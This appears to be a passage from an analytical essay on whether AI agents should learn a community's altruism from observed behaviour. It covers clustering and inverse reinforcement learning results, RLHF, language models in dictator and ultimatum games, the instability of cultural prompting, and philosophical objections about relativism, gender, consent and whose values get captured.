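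They tested it on two simulated societies. One was the firefighting task from their work on individual agents, with 15 agents who had five value systems between them. In the other, 28 agents with 14 value systems judged a car that had to reach its destination, avoid endangering pedestrians and give a comfortable ride. The table shows how well three methods predicted comparisons that they had not seen in training:

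| Method | Firefighters | Car |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier grouping method, without new questions | 91.5% | 77.1% |
| Existing method that learns policies but not groups | 92.2% | 89.0% |
| New method | 96.8% | 90.8% |

The new method usually found four of the five groups of firefighters, and four to six groups in the car task, which had 14. Merging groups is reasonable if their members want nearly the same thing, but the groups it kept were hardly distinct either. The two most similar groups disagreed about only 4% or 5% of comparisons, and sometimes two groups with different weights led to the same policy.

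A program that merges groups to keep its summary short may leave out a small community with unusual values. The representativeness score is an average over people, so if 3% of a society has its own view of what it owes to strangers, ignoring that view completely can lower the score by at most three percentage points.

### Whether people agree on what helps

Like the method for individual agents, both versions of this method assume that everyone broadly agrees on what serves each value. Altruism is a good test of this assumption because some people, such as the Au and Gnau, may see a large gift as a burden.

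Suppose two communities face the same choice, with these invented values:

| Option | Loss to the giver | Benefit to the receiver, according to the first community | Benefit to the receiver, according to the second community |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small gift | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Large gift | 4 | 6 | −2 |

Everyone in both communities puts a weight of 0.6 on the receiver's benefit and 0.4 on their own loss. In the first community, the large gift scores 2.0 and the small one 1.4, so members give the large gift. In the second, the small gift also scores 1.4, but the large one scores −2.8, so members give the small gift.

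Suppose a program applies the first community's groundings to everyone. The small gift is then the best option only for weights between 0.25 and 0.5. The program wrongly infers that the second community cares less about other people, when its members care exactly as much and are trying not to burden anybody. It would also put the two communities in different groups for the wrong reason.

As a safeguard, the method calculates coherence, the share of people's judgements about each value that the shared groundings reproduce. If the two communities are equally large and everyone compares all three pairs of options, people agree that a small gift is better for the receiver than nothing, but split evenly on the two comparisons that involve the large gift. No shared grounding can then score above 67%, which should alert the researchers. But if the second community is only a tenth of the population,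 coherence can reach 93% while the program is wrong about every large gift to that community's members. To notice this, researchers would have to calculate coherence separately for each community, which requires knowing who belongs to which.

The studies so far have not tested this assumption. Coherence was perfect in the rail study, but the researchers had written the judgements about time, cost and comfort from their own definitions, without asking the travellers what they considered comfortable. In the simulations, the researchers gave all the agents the same groundings.

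The rail study also shows how a value's meaning can shift to fit the data. The researchers left comfort undefined when one route had fewer changes but the other had more frequent trains, which happened in 28% of cases. With only one group, the program put almost all the weight on comfort, and the researchers suspect that it filled in the undefined cases so that "comfort" would predict people's choices. A program with a loosely defined value called "helping" could do the same, and its altruism weight would then be hard to interpret.

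### Three approaches to the same cooks

For the 100 cooks from the start of this section, pooling gives a single w of 0.65. The hierarchical model gives a bell curve centred around 0.56, though no cook is near that value. Clustering into two groups comes closest to the truth, with about 58 cooks who share 9% of the time and 42 who share 50%. It still puts some cooks in the wrong group, because after only ten trips about 7% of the less generous cooks look generous by luck, and about 5% of the generous ones look ungenerous.

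The table compares predictions by the three approaches with the best possible ones, which somebody could make if they knew the size and weight of each subgroup but not who belonged to it:

| Approach | Average sharing if the neighbour's gain doubles | Future sharing by a cook who passed 2 of 10 onions | Future sharing by a cook who passed 3 of 10 onions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 50% | 15% | 33% |
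| Pooling | 71% | 26% | 26% |
| Hierarchical model | 55% | 20% | 27% |
| Clustering | 49% | 9% | 50% |

Clustering predicts the group's behaviour best, but it predicts poorly for individuals near the boundary between clusters. A single extra onion raises its prediction for a cook from 9% to 50%. The hierarchical model's predictions for the same two cooks are too cautious, but the model is never far wrong. A program could combine the two methods by giving each subgroup its own distribution and each cook a probability of belonging to it.

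Clustering does well here partly because the cooks do fall into two subgroups. If their weights varied smoothly, a program set to find two groups would still find two, but the boundary between them would be arbitrary.

Ethnic labels could mislead a program even where the ethnic groups differ. Suppose two ethnic groups each include 50 of the cooks, and 15 cooks in the first and 25 in the second are generous. The first group then shares 22% of its onions and the second 30%. A program that trained one agent on each group would correctly report that the second was more altruistic on average, with a w of 0.72 against 0.58. But every cook shares either 10% or 50% of the time, so neither agent would behave like anyone in the group it was trained on.

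Researchers could use the published data to test whether the real players were like this. They could fit pooled, hierarchical and clustered models to Round 1, with and without ethnic labels, and see which best predicted Round 3 for the participants who had received no help in between. If the labels did not improve predictions that already used a person's own ten trips, an AI system would do better to observe the person than to ask about their ethnicity.

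## Whether language models can learn a community's altruism

Watching every user make ten onion trips isn't practical for a system with millions of users. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, might offer a shortcut, because their training text includes writing about generosity by people from many cultures. A developer could try to draw on that writing by naming a community in the prompt, or could train the model further on that community's behaviour.

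### From text to ratings

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. To predict stories, sermons and advice columns well, the model has to pick up something about how people in different places treat each other. But it learns what people write about giving, which may differ from what they give. Developers then adjust the model using human judgements of its answers. Cook, Modig and colleagues write in *What Do LLMs Want?* that these processes produce tendencies similar to preferences, although the models don't want anything.

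In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score, r, on the assumption that:

P(rater prefers A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

This has the same form as the formula for sharing an onion, with answers in place of actions. Suppose 60% of raters prefer an answer that advises lending money to a neighbour over one that advises against it. The best-fitting scores then differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.41.

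The developers next train the language model to produce answers with high scores, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour. If this training works perfectly, the result is:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(r / λ)

Here λ is the strength of the penalty. If the model originally gave each piece of advice half the time and λ is 0.1, the difference in scores multiplies the odds of the generous advice by about 58. The model then gives that advice 98% of the time, although 40% of the raters preferred the other answer. The 60% preference for the generous advice may also be an average of two equally large communities, one where 90% preferred it and one where 30% did. The second community then nearly always gets advice that most of its members rejected.

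A rating also differs from an onion on the hatch as evidence of altruism, because the rater gives up nothing by choosing the generous answer and may choose it because it is clearer or more polite. In the earlier equation, the log odds of sharing were β × (w × G − C), where G is the neighbour's gain and C is what the cook gives up. For a rater, C is zero, which leaves β × w × G. Varying G therefore lets researchers learn only the product of β and w, so they can't distinguish a rater with a w of 0.27 and a β of 2 from one with a w of 0.54 and a β of 1. When people give something up to share, researchers can also vary C and estimate β and w separately.

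Ratings may be better evidence about norms, since they express what people approve of. But people often rate answers to requests that have little to do with giving. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a survey of 3,000 people in each of five countries, including Brazil and India, about answers to 60 everyday prompts, such as how to speak better in public and who the Normans were. Researchers could learn from such data that Indians and Italians like different answers, but not how much of their own money people in either country would give away.

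### Answering as a person from another country

The easiest way to adapt a model is to tell it whom to imitate. Tao, Viberg and colleagues tested this for 107 countries and territories in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2023), and a later version covers five OpenAI models up to GPT-4o. They had each model answer ten questions from international values surveys, first as "an average human being" and then as one born and living in a particular country. They used the answers to place the model on a two-dimensional map of cultural values and measured its distance from the country's real respondents.

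Without a country in the prompt, all five models were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Naming the country brought GPT-4o closer to 71% of countries, but the results varied a great deal:

| | GPT-4o's distance without the country named | Distance with the country named |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.42 | 1.57 |
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
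| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |

A model can improve on this measure without learning how countries differ. Suppose five countries have true values of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a model first answers 4 for all of them. If it switches to 2 for all of them, its average error falls from 2 to 1.2. It gets closer to three of the countries but further from the one it used to match exactly. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) reports something like this, with models' answers for all countries close together near the middle of almost every scale. A shift to the middle can't fully explain Tao and colleagues' results, though, because GPT-4o got very close to Jordan, which is far from the models' starting position.

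The ten questions cover matters such as respect for authority, and none measures what people give up for others. Tao and colleagues also warn that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in ordinary use.

*Large Language Models as Synthetic Respondents for Economic Preferences*, a 2026 preprint, describes how eight models answered the Global Preferences Survey in the roles of about 70,000 of its original respondents from 74 countries. The survey includes two questions about giving. Each prompt gave details such as the person's age, gender and region. The models' answers agreed modestly with those of the real individuals, but the agreement got worse when the researchers averaged the answers by country. Averaging normally improves agreement because random errors cancel out, so the models probably made systematic errors about whole countries.

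Across all the preferences in the survey, the models matched the human pattern in 77% of comparisons by gender, age or cognitive ability, but in only 50% of comparisons between countries with different cultural values. For altruism alone, they matched it in about 61% of those country comparisons. The models did better for richer countries, even when poorer countries had larger populations or more internet users.

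Even a perfect match would show only that the model can reproduce what people say about their generosity. Falk and colleagues chose the survey's questions partly because answers to them had predicted behaviour in experiments. *Measuring Economic Preferences with Behavioral Experiments and Surveys Across the Globe* (Kosfeld, Sharafi and colleagues, 2026) repeated that check with almost 2,000 people in China, Colombia, Iran, Kenya and the United States, and found that answers to many of the questions correlate with choices involving real money. So the survey is a reasonable first test, but a model that passed it would still need a test against costly choices.

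### Language models in economic games

Researchers have also had models play the games economists use with people. A model that gives away 40 dollars in a dictator game loses nothing, so its choice is more like a person's answer to a hypothetical question than a real gift.

When the prompt doesn't mention a nationality, models are often more generous than people. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), GPT, DeepSeek and Qwen all gave away more than human players in the dictator game. Cook and colleagues found that most models prefer equal splits, and estimated that they are more averse to inequality than people in similar experiments. When the researchers hid the social context, the models' choices moved towards keeping more. Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol's public benchmark tests how well models predict the way people balance self-interest against the interests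 of others. GPT-4 and GPT-4o consistently predicted too much altruism.

Language models differ too much to have a single level of altruism. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) compared ten models with human proposers and found that four were consistently more generous than the people. Only five of the ten offered more in the ultimatum game, where the recipient can refuse the offer, than in the dictator game, as a player who feared refusal would. In *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) report that some models offer more than half in the ultimatum game, as the whale hunters of Lamalera did on average.

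*LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations* (González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja, 2025) is the most direct attempt to reproduce cultural differences in these games, and it used some of the same societies as Henrich and colleagues. The researchers had language models write profiles of six small-scale societies from web pages, then told GPT-3.5 to answer as a representative member of each. In the dictator and ultimatum games, the model accepted or rejected every split from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and the researchers repeated each task 100 times.

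The answers differed significantly between societies. The Machiguenga and Tsimané agents, whose societies cooperate mainly within families, were more self-interested than the agent for the Aché, hunter-gatherers in Paraguay who share their catch. This is the right general pattern, but González Bonorino and colleagues claim only a qualitative resemblance to human behaviour. Their agents also refused ultimatum offers more often than real people had. The researchers suggest that the societies may have changed since the fieldwork, for example by becoming more involved in markets. That could be true, but the comparison is a weak test if a mismatch can count as evidence that the people have changed.

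Also, the 100 repetitions measure how much one model's output varies when it gets the same profile each time, not how much the Machiguenga differ among themselves. Henrich and colleagues' results have been public since 2001, so GPT-3.5 may have been recalling them. A prediction about people whom nobody has tested would avoid this problem. The study includes one for the Yanomami of the Amazon, whose agent gave relatively little but often refused low offers. González Bonorino and colleagues say the ideal test would be to have an agent for such a population play the games before researchers run them in the field.

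The language of the game also affects models' behaviour. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), versions of Claude, Mistral and ChatGPT played ten rounds of a public goods game, in which players decide whether to pay into a pot that grows and benefits everyone. Cooperation started at roughly 40–60% in both English and Vietnamese, but often fell faster in Vietnamese. *The Language of Bargaining* (2026) compares ultimatum games between models in English, Hindi, Gujarati and Punjabi. With one version of the prompt, the language significantly affected the second player's payoff but not the first's.

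These results do not show how Vietnamese or Gujarati speakers behave, because the models may be worse at following instructions in languages with less training text. To tell a cultural difference from a loss of skill, researchers would need to compare the models with people playing the same games in the same languages. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) makes such a comparison for gambles rather than gifts, using survey data from four cities. For Hong Kong and Nanjing, the two models it tested were further from the human answers in Chinese than in English, even though Chinese was closer to most respondents' daily lives.

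### Whether the measurements are stable

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, object that a model's apparent culture can depend on trivial details of the test. They gave five leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 survey questions that people in 15 countries had answered. Reversing the order of the options, or asking for the text of an option instead of its number, often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between the countries' human answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

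The same thing happened when models chose between job applicants' cover letters. Changes of role that should hardly matter, such as casting the model as a career coach instead of a hiring manager, significantly altered how it compared individualist letters with collectivist ones.

Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the value of saving lives in different countries. Its answers ranked 11 countries when it had to favour one side, but it answered "no preference" every time when it had that option. Similarly, people in List's dictator game gave much less once they could also take money. People's choices therefore depend on the options too, but Khan and colleagues compare the models' shifts with differences between countries, not with how far people would shift under the same changes.

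They also tried to make the models answer like people from particular countries. With an ordinary prompt, the models' answers were on average 6.14 times as far from the human answers as one country's answers were from another's. Automatically optimised prompts cut this to 1.94. So a developer who wanted to know what Nigerians think would, on average, do better to use people's answers from another country than to ask a model to imitate Nigerians.

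Part of this gap may come from comparing a single answer with a national average. On a four-point scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1, neighbouring options are 0.33 apart. A model that always picked the option nearest to the average could still be off by up to 0.17, which is more than the typical difference between countries. Asking the model what percentage of people choose each option would be a fairer test.

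*Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to a reply. It repeats Tao and colleagues' test on other models and finds that naming a country still has a consistent effect. Optimised prompts usually worked better than handwritten ones. These results don't contradict Khan and colleagues, because a prompt can move a model's average answer in the right direction while its answers to particular questions remain erratic. Tao and colleagues averaged over ten wordings, which reduces the noise from wording but would not remove a bias caused by the order of the options.

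Khan and colleagues themselves say stable measurements may be possible in specific circumstances. Stability also seems to vary a lot between models. The Centre for Human Progress' *Teaching AI Agents to Cooperate* (2026) cites a test in which four frontier models changed between 0% and 22% of their moral judgements, depending on the model, when the same considerations came in a different order.

The same objection applies to games. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) doubt that earlier results from models playing dictator games in assigned roles are robust, and propose repeating each game with several neutral versions of the prompt. In *Can Machines Think Like Humans*, Ma (2026) found that assigning a model a human identity was not enough to make it give as people do, and that how closely its giving matched people's varied with the model and the wording,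 in no clear pattern.

### Training on what people chose

Developers can train a model on records of human choices instead of describing a community in the prompt. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) rewrote 160 psychology experiments as text, with more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 participants, and trained a language model to predict each choice. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) identifies the starting model as Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. It calls Centaur's predictions remarkably good but questions whether they show that the model works like a human mind.

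For altruism, this approach has an advantage over training on ratings, which can turn a modest majority into near-unanimity. If people pass 20% of their onions, the best-fitting model gives passing a probability of 20%. But Centaur copies choices without inferring a separate reward function. It might predict more sharing when the neighbour's gain doubles, because it has seen other experiments and a lot of text, but its training doesn't require it to find the right w.

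Centaur's data are also poorly suited to learning how communities differ in giving. They include some cross-cultural studies, but Binz and colleagues acknowledge a strong bias towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic populations. The data concentrate on learning and decision-making, and Binz and colleagues list economic games among the areas to add later. Centaur's success at predicting held-out participants therefore does not show whether it can predict that one community gives more than another.

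### Fine-tuning a model before deployment

Rajesh Rao suggested to the University of Washington that a company could fine-tune its model to learn a culture's values before deploying it there. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, specialised set of data. Tao and colleagues note that fine-tuning on culturally relevant data can align a model more closely with a culture, but that few organisations can afford it. They give a Swedish version of GPT and a Japanese government project as examples.

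The proposal appears to be untested for altruism. The agents in the cooking-game study were not language models. The studies of language models in economic games mostly change the prompt without changing the model, while Centaur's training pooled data from people in many experiments. None of these studies trained a language model on one community's costly giving and then checked it against new members of that community.

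A company could teach a language model a community's altruism in at least two ways. It could write out choices in which people gave something up to help others and train the model to predict them, as Binz and colleagues did. Or it could use IRL to infer a reward function from those choices, then train the language model to score well on that function instead of on a reward model based on ratings. The second way is closer to Rao's idea, but IRL needs a model of what each action leads to. Such a model is easy to build for a small kitchen but very hard to build for a conversation about whether to lend money to a cousin.

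An apparent success could be misleading, because models are often too generous before they are trained on a community's behaviour. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model gives away 45% in a dictator game, while people give 20% in one community and 28% in another. After training on the first community, the model gives 21%. Its error for the second community has also fallen, from 17 percentage points to 7, though it has seen no data from there. A company that tested the model only on the first community, before and after training, might conclude that the model had learned that community's culture, when it had mostly learned to be less generous in general.

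The company would therefore need to compare its model with one trained on a different community and one trained on everybody, as was done with the cooking-game agents. It should also include the original model with the community named in its prompt, and test all of them under several wordings. The model trained on everybody may well match the local one, because altruism varies much more within countries than between them.

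The company would also have to check what else the training had changed. A model that has learned to keep 80% of the money in a game may start advising users to give less to charity, or become less likely to help them. The company could not tell from the community's records of costly choices whether its members wanted either change.

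## Whose values are captured, and whether a machine should follow them

Better records could tell a company more exactly how much people in a community give away, but not whether its AI system ought to give the same amount. Oliveira and colleagues think AI systems should adapt to the cultures they work in, and we can set out the case for this as three premises:

1. Cultures differ so much that no universal moral code is available for machines.
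2. A machine should therefore act on the values of the community it serves.
3. A community's average behaviour expresses its values.

If all three are true, a machine should observe how people in a community behave on average and behave the same way. Oliveira and colleagues need only a somewhat weaker version, since they do not claim that a universal code is impossible. They also write that researchers still have to check how well a learned model reflects the values people actually hold.

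### Shared rules, different weights

Moral rules may vary less than behaviour does. *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019) tested a theory that morality is a set of solutions to recurring problems of cooperation. The theory predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven things: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting what others already possess. The researchers studied ethnographic accounts of 60 societies, and Curry concluded that everyone shares a common moral code, according to Quartz's *The seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*.

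Even if he is right, people who share a moral code can act very differently. Suppose a woman has $100 to spare, her cousin is behind on the rent, and her village is collecting for a well. In one community people put a weight of 0.6 on a relative's gain and 0.3 on the village's, and in another they do the reverse. If the money would do equal good either way, she pays the rent in the first community and gives to the well in the second. An ethnographer would record that both communities approve of helping kin and helping the group, but a machine in charge of the $100 couldn't decide how to spend it from those shared rules alone.

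The seven rules also leave out much of what we have called altruism, because none of them is about giving up something for a stranger outside the group.

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that even somebody who had discovered the true moral theory could not expect to persuade everyone else of it, so building it into AI would mean imposing it on them. He looks instead for principles that people with different moral views may accept for different reasons, which the philosopher John Rawls called an overlapping consensus. Gabriel's main example is human rights. Some people support them because they think life is sacred and others because they think rights reduce harm, and African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought all contain justifications for them.

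Agreement of this kind is strongest on what people must not do to each other. Gabriel notes that rights against being harmed have wide support but give little guidance about which goals to pursue, while rights to receive goods and services give more guidance but have much less support. Altruism is mostly about what people provide to each other, where support is weak.

Gabriel describes a 2019 review of 84 codes of AI ethics, which found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. A designer could follow all five principles and still not know how much an agent should give away. Interpretations of the principles also varied between codes, and people in Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in writing them.

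The claim that no universal code exists therefore seems too strong. People may well agree on a few limits, such as a ban on violence. They are much less likely to agree on a universal altruism weight, and cultural learning could help there.

### Why local practice does not settle what is right

Even if there is no universal weight, a machine shouldn't necessarily use the local one. Gabriel cites the distinction between facts and values to argue that we can't work out what people ought to do just by studying what they do or believe, because they could be mistaken. To conclude that a machine should share 20% of its onions because people here do, we must also assume either that 20% is about right or that the machine should copy people even when they are wrong.

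A moral relativist can add the first of these by definition, because relativism holds that whatever a community approves of is right in that community. But this implies that a woman who campaigns for her town to do more for the poor is wrong until she has persuaded most of her neighbours, and then becomes right. Relativism also does little to support the rule that machines everywhere should respect local values, since that rule is meant to apply to every community. If one community approved of forcing its customs on the next, a relativist would have no independent ground for objecting.

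We can reject relativism and still want machines to adapt to local values, for several reasons. The same principle can require different acts in different places. If a machine should help people without burdening them, it should offer large gifts where people welcome them and small ones among the Au and Gnau, where accepting a large gift can create an obligation. Gabriel also points out that shared moral beliefs help communities solve collective problems. A machine that ignored the local custom of paying into a village collection might weaken that custom. Finally, designers from elsewhere often understand a community less well than its members do.

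These reasons support adapting to a community's practices unless they do serious harm, whereas the relativist's reason supports adapting even then. Gabriel similarly argues that developers may need to build in constraints against oppressive practices, even those with wide support.

Local values also can't settle disputes between communities. Suppose one agent learns from its village that neighbours should divide scarce water equally, while another learns from the next village that families should look after their own first. Even if each agent represents its village perfectly, the two need a principle from outside both villages to agree on how to share the river between them.

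### What people outside the community are owed

A decision about giving also affects the recipient, who may not belong to the community whose values the machine has learned. The people in the training data are usually the givers. In the cooking game, the agents learned only from participants in the easier kitchen, and participants had no way to express what they thought a better-placed neighbour owed them. The learned values therefore reflect what people gave when they had the advantage.

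Whose values a system learns matters more where people are generous to friends and not to strangers, as in some of the groups Butovskaya and colleagues studied. It's fine for a woman's own agent to learn that she gives more to her friends, because the money is hers. But if a housing office's system learned the same habit from the town's residents, newcomers would wait longer for homes to which they also have a claim, under a standard they had no part in setting.

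We can get some idea of a standard that takes both sides into account by asking what people would choose if they did not know which side they would be on. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe an argument of this kind by the economist John Harsanyi. Somebody with an equal chance of being the giver or the receiver can expect:

½ × giver's gain + ½ × receiver's gain

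To maximize this, a giver should count the receiver's gain as much as their own, which means a w of 1. In the onion examples, communities that shared 10% and 20% of the time had w values of only 0.27 and 0.54.

Rawls used a similar thought experiment but reached a different conclusion. Gabriel suggests that people in this position might give priority to the worst off. On a strong version of that principle, AI would have to benefit the world's poorest people to count as aligned with human values.

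Both standards are very demanding, and people might reject them even behind the veil, because they would know they had their own lives to lead. So the thought experiment doesn't give an exact weight, but it is a reason to doubt that the average behaviour of people who have the onions is a fair standard for those who don't.

### Learned prejudice and the standard behind a filter

Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that a machine could learn stereotypes, prejudice and discrimination if these were common in the community it observed. Children acquire implicit racial biases by watching adults, and AI systems have acquired biases from their training data. The researchers say designers could add filters that monitor what the machine learns from and what it does, and block anything discriminatory, illegal or contrary to the society's principles.

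Suppose, with invented figures, that players pass 30% of their onions to neighbours from their own ethnic group and 10% to everyone else. The usual formula gives weights of 0.72 and 0.27. Each weight is attached to a feature that people can read, so a designer can spot the difference and then has to decide what to do about it. Oliveira and colleagues reasonably count this readability as an advantage of their method.

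A designer who wants the system to treat everyone equally still has to choose how much weight each person gets. The designer could raise everyone to 0.72, lower everyone to 0.27, or pick something in between, and the records of what people did can't show which is best. A filter also has to allow some kinds of favouritism. Most people think it's fine to help a sister before a stranger, but not to help a white stranger before a black one, and both preferences appear in the data as a higher weight for some recipients.

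The designer therefore needs a standard, which could come from three main sources. The community's own opinion would rule out behaviour that its members disapprove of, such as a few players' spite, but not a prejudice that most of them share. The law is more independent, but legislators may have the same prejudices as voters. A principle from outside the community, such as a human right to equal treatment, could rule out both the spite and the prejudice, but using one means accepting that some universal principles are available after all.

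A modified version of the proposal is still defensible. A machine could learn from the community how much people give, within limits that come from another source. Oliveira and colleagues are right that their method is compatible with filters. But much of the machine's moral judgement would then depend on those filters, and inverse reinforcement learning can't supply the standards they need.

### Conduct and the values people endorse

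A community's behaviour doesn't always show what its members value, because people often fall short of their own standards. A man who thinks he should give a tenth of his income to charity may give 2% and feel bad about it. If an agent learns from him to give 2%, it has adopted a standard that he himself thinks is too low.

People's circumstances also affect what they ask for. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that people who have had hard lives and few opportunities may come to accept having little. A neighbour who has never received help may stop asking for it. A machine that had learned to respond to requests would then help her less than someone better off who was used to asking.

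Some people give more than they would choose to because others expect it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that some of the norms that influence people's preferences are oppressive. Suppose women in a village spend 40% of their free time caring for relatives and men spend 10%. Some of the women may think this is right, while others may do it because their families would be angry if they stopped. Their behaviour fits both explanations, so an agent trained on it would volunteer each woman's time at the higher rate, whether or not she thought the arrangement was right.

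In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?*, the political philosopher Okin argues that anyone who claims rights for a cultural group should make sure that its women are consulted and that elders or men do not speak for everyone. One of her cases is a successful lawyer in India who divorced his wife after 40 years of marriage, when she was 73 and had raised five children. Under Muslim divorce law, as Okin describes it, he had to support her for only a few months. The Supreme Court ordered him to pay more, under a law against leaving people destitute. Parliament overturned the ruling in 1986 after an outcry among Muslims, who objected to a mainly Hindu state interpreting their law.

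A machine that had recorded what husbands in that community paid after divorce would have learned a standard of support that suited husbands. It would not have learned the wives' view, because they had little to give and no power to set the terms. Okin also describes Orthodox Jewish divorce law in Israel, under which a wife can't remarry unless her husband agrees to release her. She uses both cases to argue that a husband who can leave a marriage more easily than his wife has more say within it.

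Even asking women what they think may not be enough. Okin acknowledges in *Susan Okin Responds* that some women, especially older ones, have no complaints about their subordinate position and help to pass it on. Their approval may be a sincere value or a product of pressure to accept that position, and neither a survey nor a record of their behaviour can easily show which.

Okin's critics think she misdescribes the problem. Volpp, in *Feminism versus Multiculturalism*, objects that setting feminism against multiculturalism assumes minority women are victims of their cultures. She argues that this hides forces other than culture that affect women's lives, and overlooks what women do for themselves under patriarchy. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, complains that Okin judges minority cultures from the standpoint of Western liberal ones. These are good reasons not to assume that a woman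 who gives a lot of her time to relatives must be acting under pressure, but they don't justify inferring her values from a group average.

These writers may also agree more than the titles suggest. Will Kymlicka is a leading defender of cultural rights, but Halley observes in *Culture Constrains* that he is as ready as Okin to criticise a culture that infringes its members' liberty. She thinks they disagree mainly about how common and serious such infringements are.

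In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998), the philosopher Uma Narayan argues more generally against treating each culture as though it had a fixed essence. She adds that some forms of cultural relativism make the same mistake. Someone who says "that's just how they do things there" may mean to be respectful, but still assumes that "they" agree. A single learned value of 0.27 for everyone in the United States with roots in Latin America can encourage the same assumption.

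The average also leaves out disagreement. If 70 people in a town think that everyone should give to beggars and 30 think that this keeps people poor, an agent trained on the average would give somewhat less than the 70 want and more than the 30 want. Neither side's reasons would affect what the agent did next, even though the 30 may yet persuade the others.

Many people also belong to several groups. A woman with a Mexican mother and a Polish father may give as her church expects on Sundays and as her colleagues do at work. There's no reason to think that her own w is 0.175, halfway between the two learned averages of 0.27 and 0.08.

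### A user who rejects her assigned agent

Suppose a bank offers an agent that manages customers' savings and can make small gifts to people in need. The bank assigns agents by ethnicity. Ana ticks "Latino" on a form and gets an agent with a w of 0.27, while White customers get one with a w of 0.08. Ana sends money to her mother every month and thinks helping strangers is the government's job.

Suppose the agent can make a gift that would keep a stranger out of debt for a month but has a 5% chance of putting Ana in debt for a month. If, as in the donation task, a month without money counts twice as much for the giver, the expected loss is 2 × 0.05, or 0.10. This is less than 0.27, so the agent makes the gift, and Ana complains. The White-trained agent would have kept the money, because 0.10 is more than 0.08.

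Ethnicity was a poor guide to how much any one person shared in the cooking game, so it would be a weak defence for the bank to say that the figure comes from people like Ana. She also knows far more about her own views than the bank can learn from the ethnicity box on a form.

The bank could instead offer her the White-trained agent, which would behave roughly as she wants, under a label that doesn't describe her. But if she can choose her level of giving, the labels aren't useful, and the bank may as well offer everyone the same range of settings.

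Third, the agent could learn from her refusals. Suppose it starts from a group figure of giving on 20% of occasions, and gives this figure the same weight as ten observed decisions of hers. After she refuses ten gifts, its estimate falls to 10%, and after forty it falls to 4%. This is sensible when a customer has expressed no opinion, but Ana has already told the bank what she wants and shouldn't have to prove it by refusing forty gifts to strangers.

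The most interesting reply is that Ana's community has some claim on her. If there is a norm of giving, her neighbours may think badly of her for ignoring it, but they can tell her so, and she can argue with them or change her mind. An agent that donates her money regardless leaves her no chance to do either. By the definition used so far, its gift isn't even altruistic, because Ana pays for it rather than the agent.

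The same goes for a White customer who wants to give more than his agent allows. The fact that other White people shared few onions is not a good reason to hold him to 0.08.

The answer changes if the money isn't Ana's. Suppose she works at a food bank and uses an agent to decide which families get parcels. The agent should base its decisions on the food bank's purpose and on what its donors and the families can reasonably expect. Ana's view that strangers should rely on the government is no reason for the agent to turn families away.

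### Who belongs, who agreed and who benefits

Somebody has to decide who counts as a member of a community before a machine can learn the community's average behaviour. Oliveira and colleagues let participants identify their own group, which respects people's view of who they are, but the researchers chose the categories. They could have divided the same 300 people by politics. Among those who received help in Round 2, left-leaning participants then shared more than centrists, though the researchers say studying this properly would need a larger sample. They could also have trained one agent on people under 28, the median age, and another on everyone else.

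The choice of who counts as a member can change the result a great deal. Suppose a community has 60 immigrants who share 30% of the time and 40 of their adult children who share 10% of the time. The average is 22% if the children count as members and 30% if they don't. A religious leader, a government or a company could therefore change the community's measured values by redefining who belongs to it, without changing anybody's behaviour.

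Consent is also harder to get for a community than for an experiment. A university ethics board approved the cooking-game study, and every participant ticked a consent box before starting. But an agent trained on 110 people could affect millions of others who share their ethnicity and never consented. Even someone who refuses to take part can't stop a company from drawing conclusions about people like them.

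In ordinary life, a machine would also observe people who had not signed up. To learn how a user treats her neighbours, it would have to record the neighbours, including what they need and when they ask for help.

Asking for consent could make the data less accurate. People who know that a machine is recording their generosity may give more than usual, as people do when they can build a reputation, and those who refuse to be recorded may differ from those who agree. A company might record more typical behaviour by watching people secretly, but that would be seriously wrong even if nobody found out.

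A machine that has learned how a community gives could also use that knowledge to exploit its members. Oliveira and colleagues warn that bad actors could use AI agents to mimic people's cultural identities and gain their trust on a large scale. For example, where a gift creates an obligation, a fraudulent agent could send a small, appropriate gift, wait the customary time, and then ask for a loan. A filter that looked for discrimination or unusual behaviour might miss this, because each step would follow local custom.

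The line between adapting to people and manipulating them isn't always clear. Oliveira and colleagues also suggest that culturally attuned AI may attract more users and succeed commercially, partly for the same reason it would help a fraudster. One useful test is whether people would still be happy with the agent's manners if they knew it was a machine and whose interests it served. Companies can disclose both facts, though people may still trust a familiar manner after being told.

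### Other ways to choose the values

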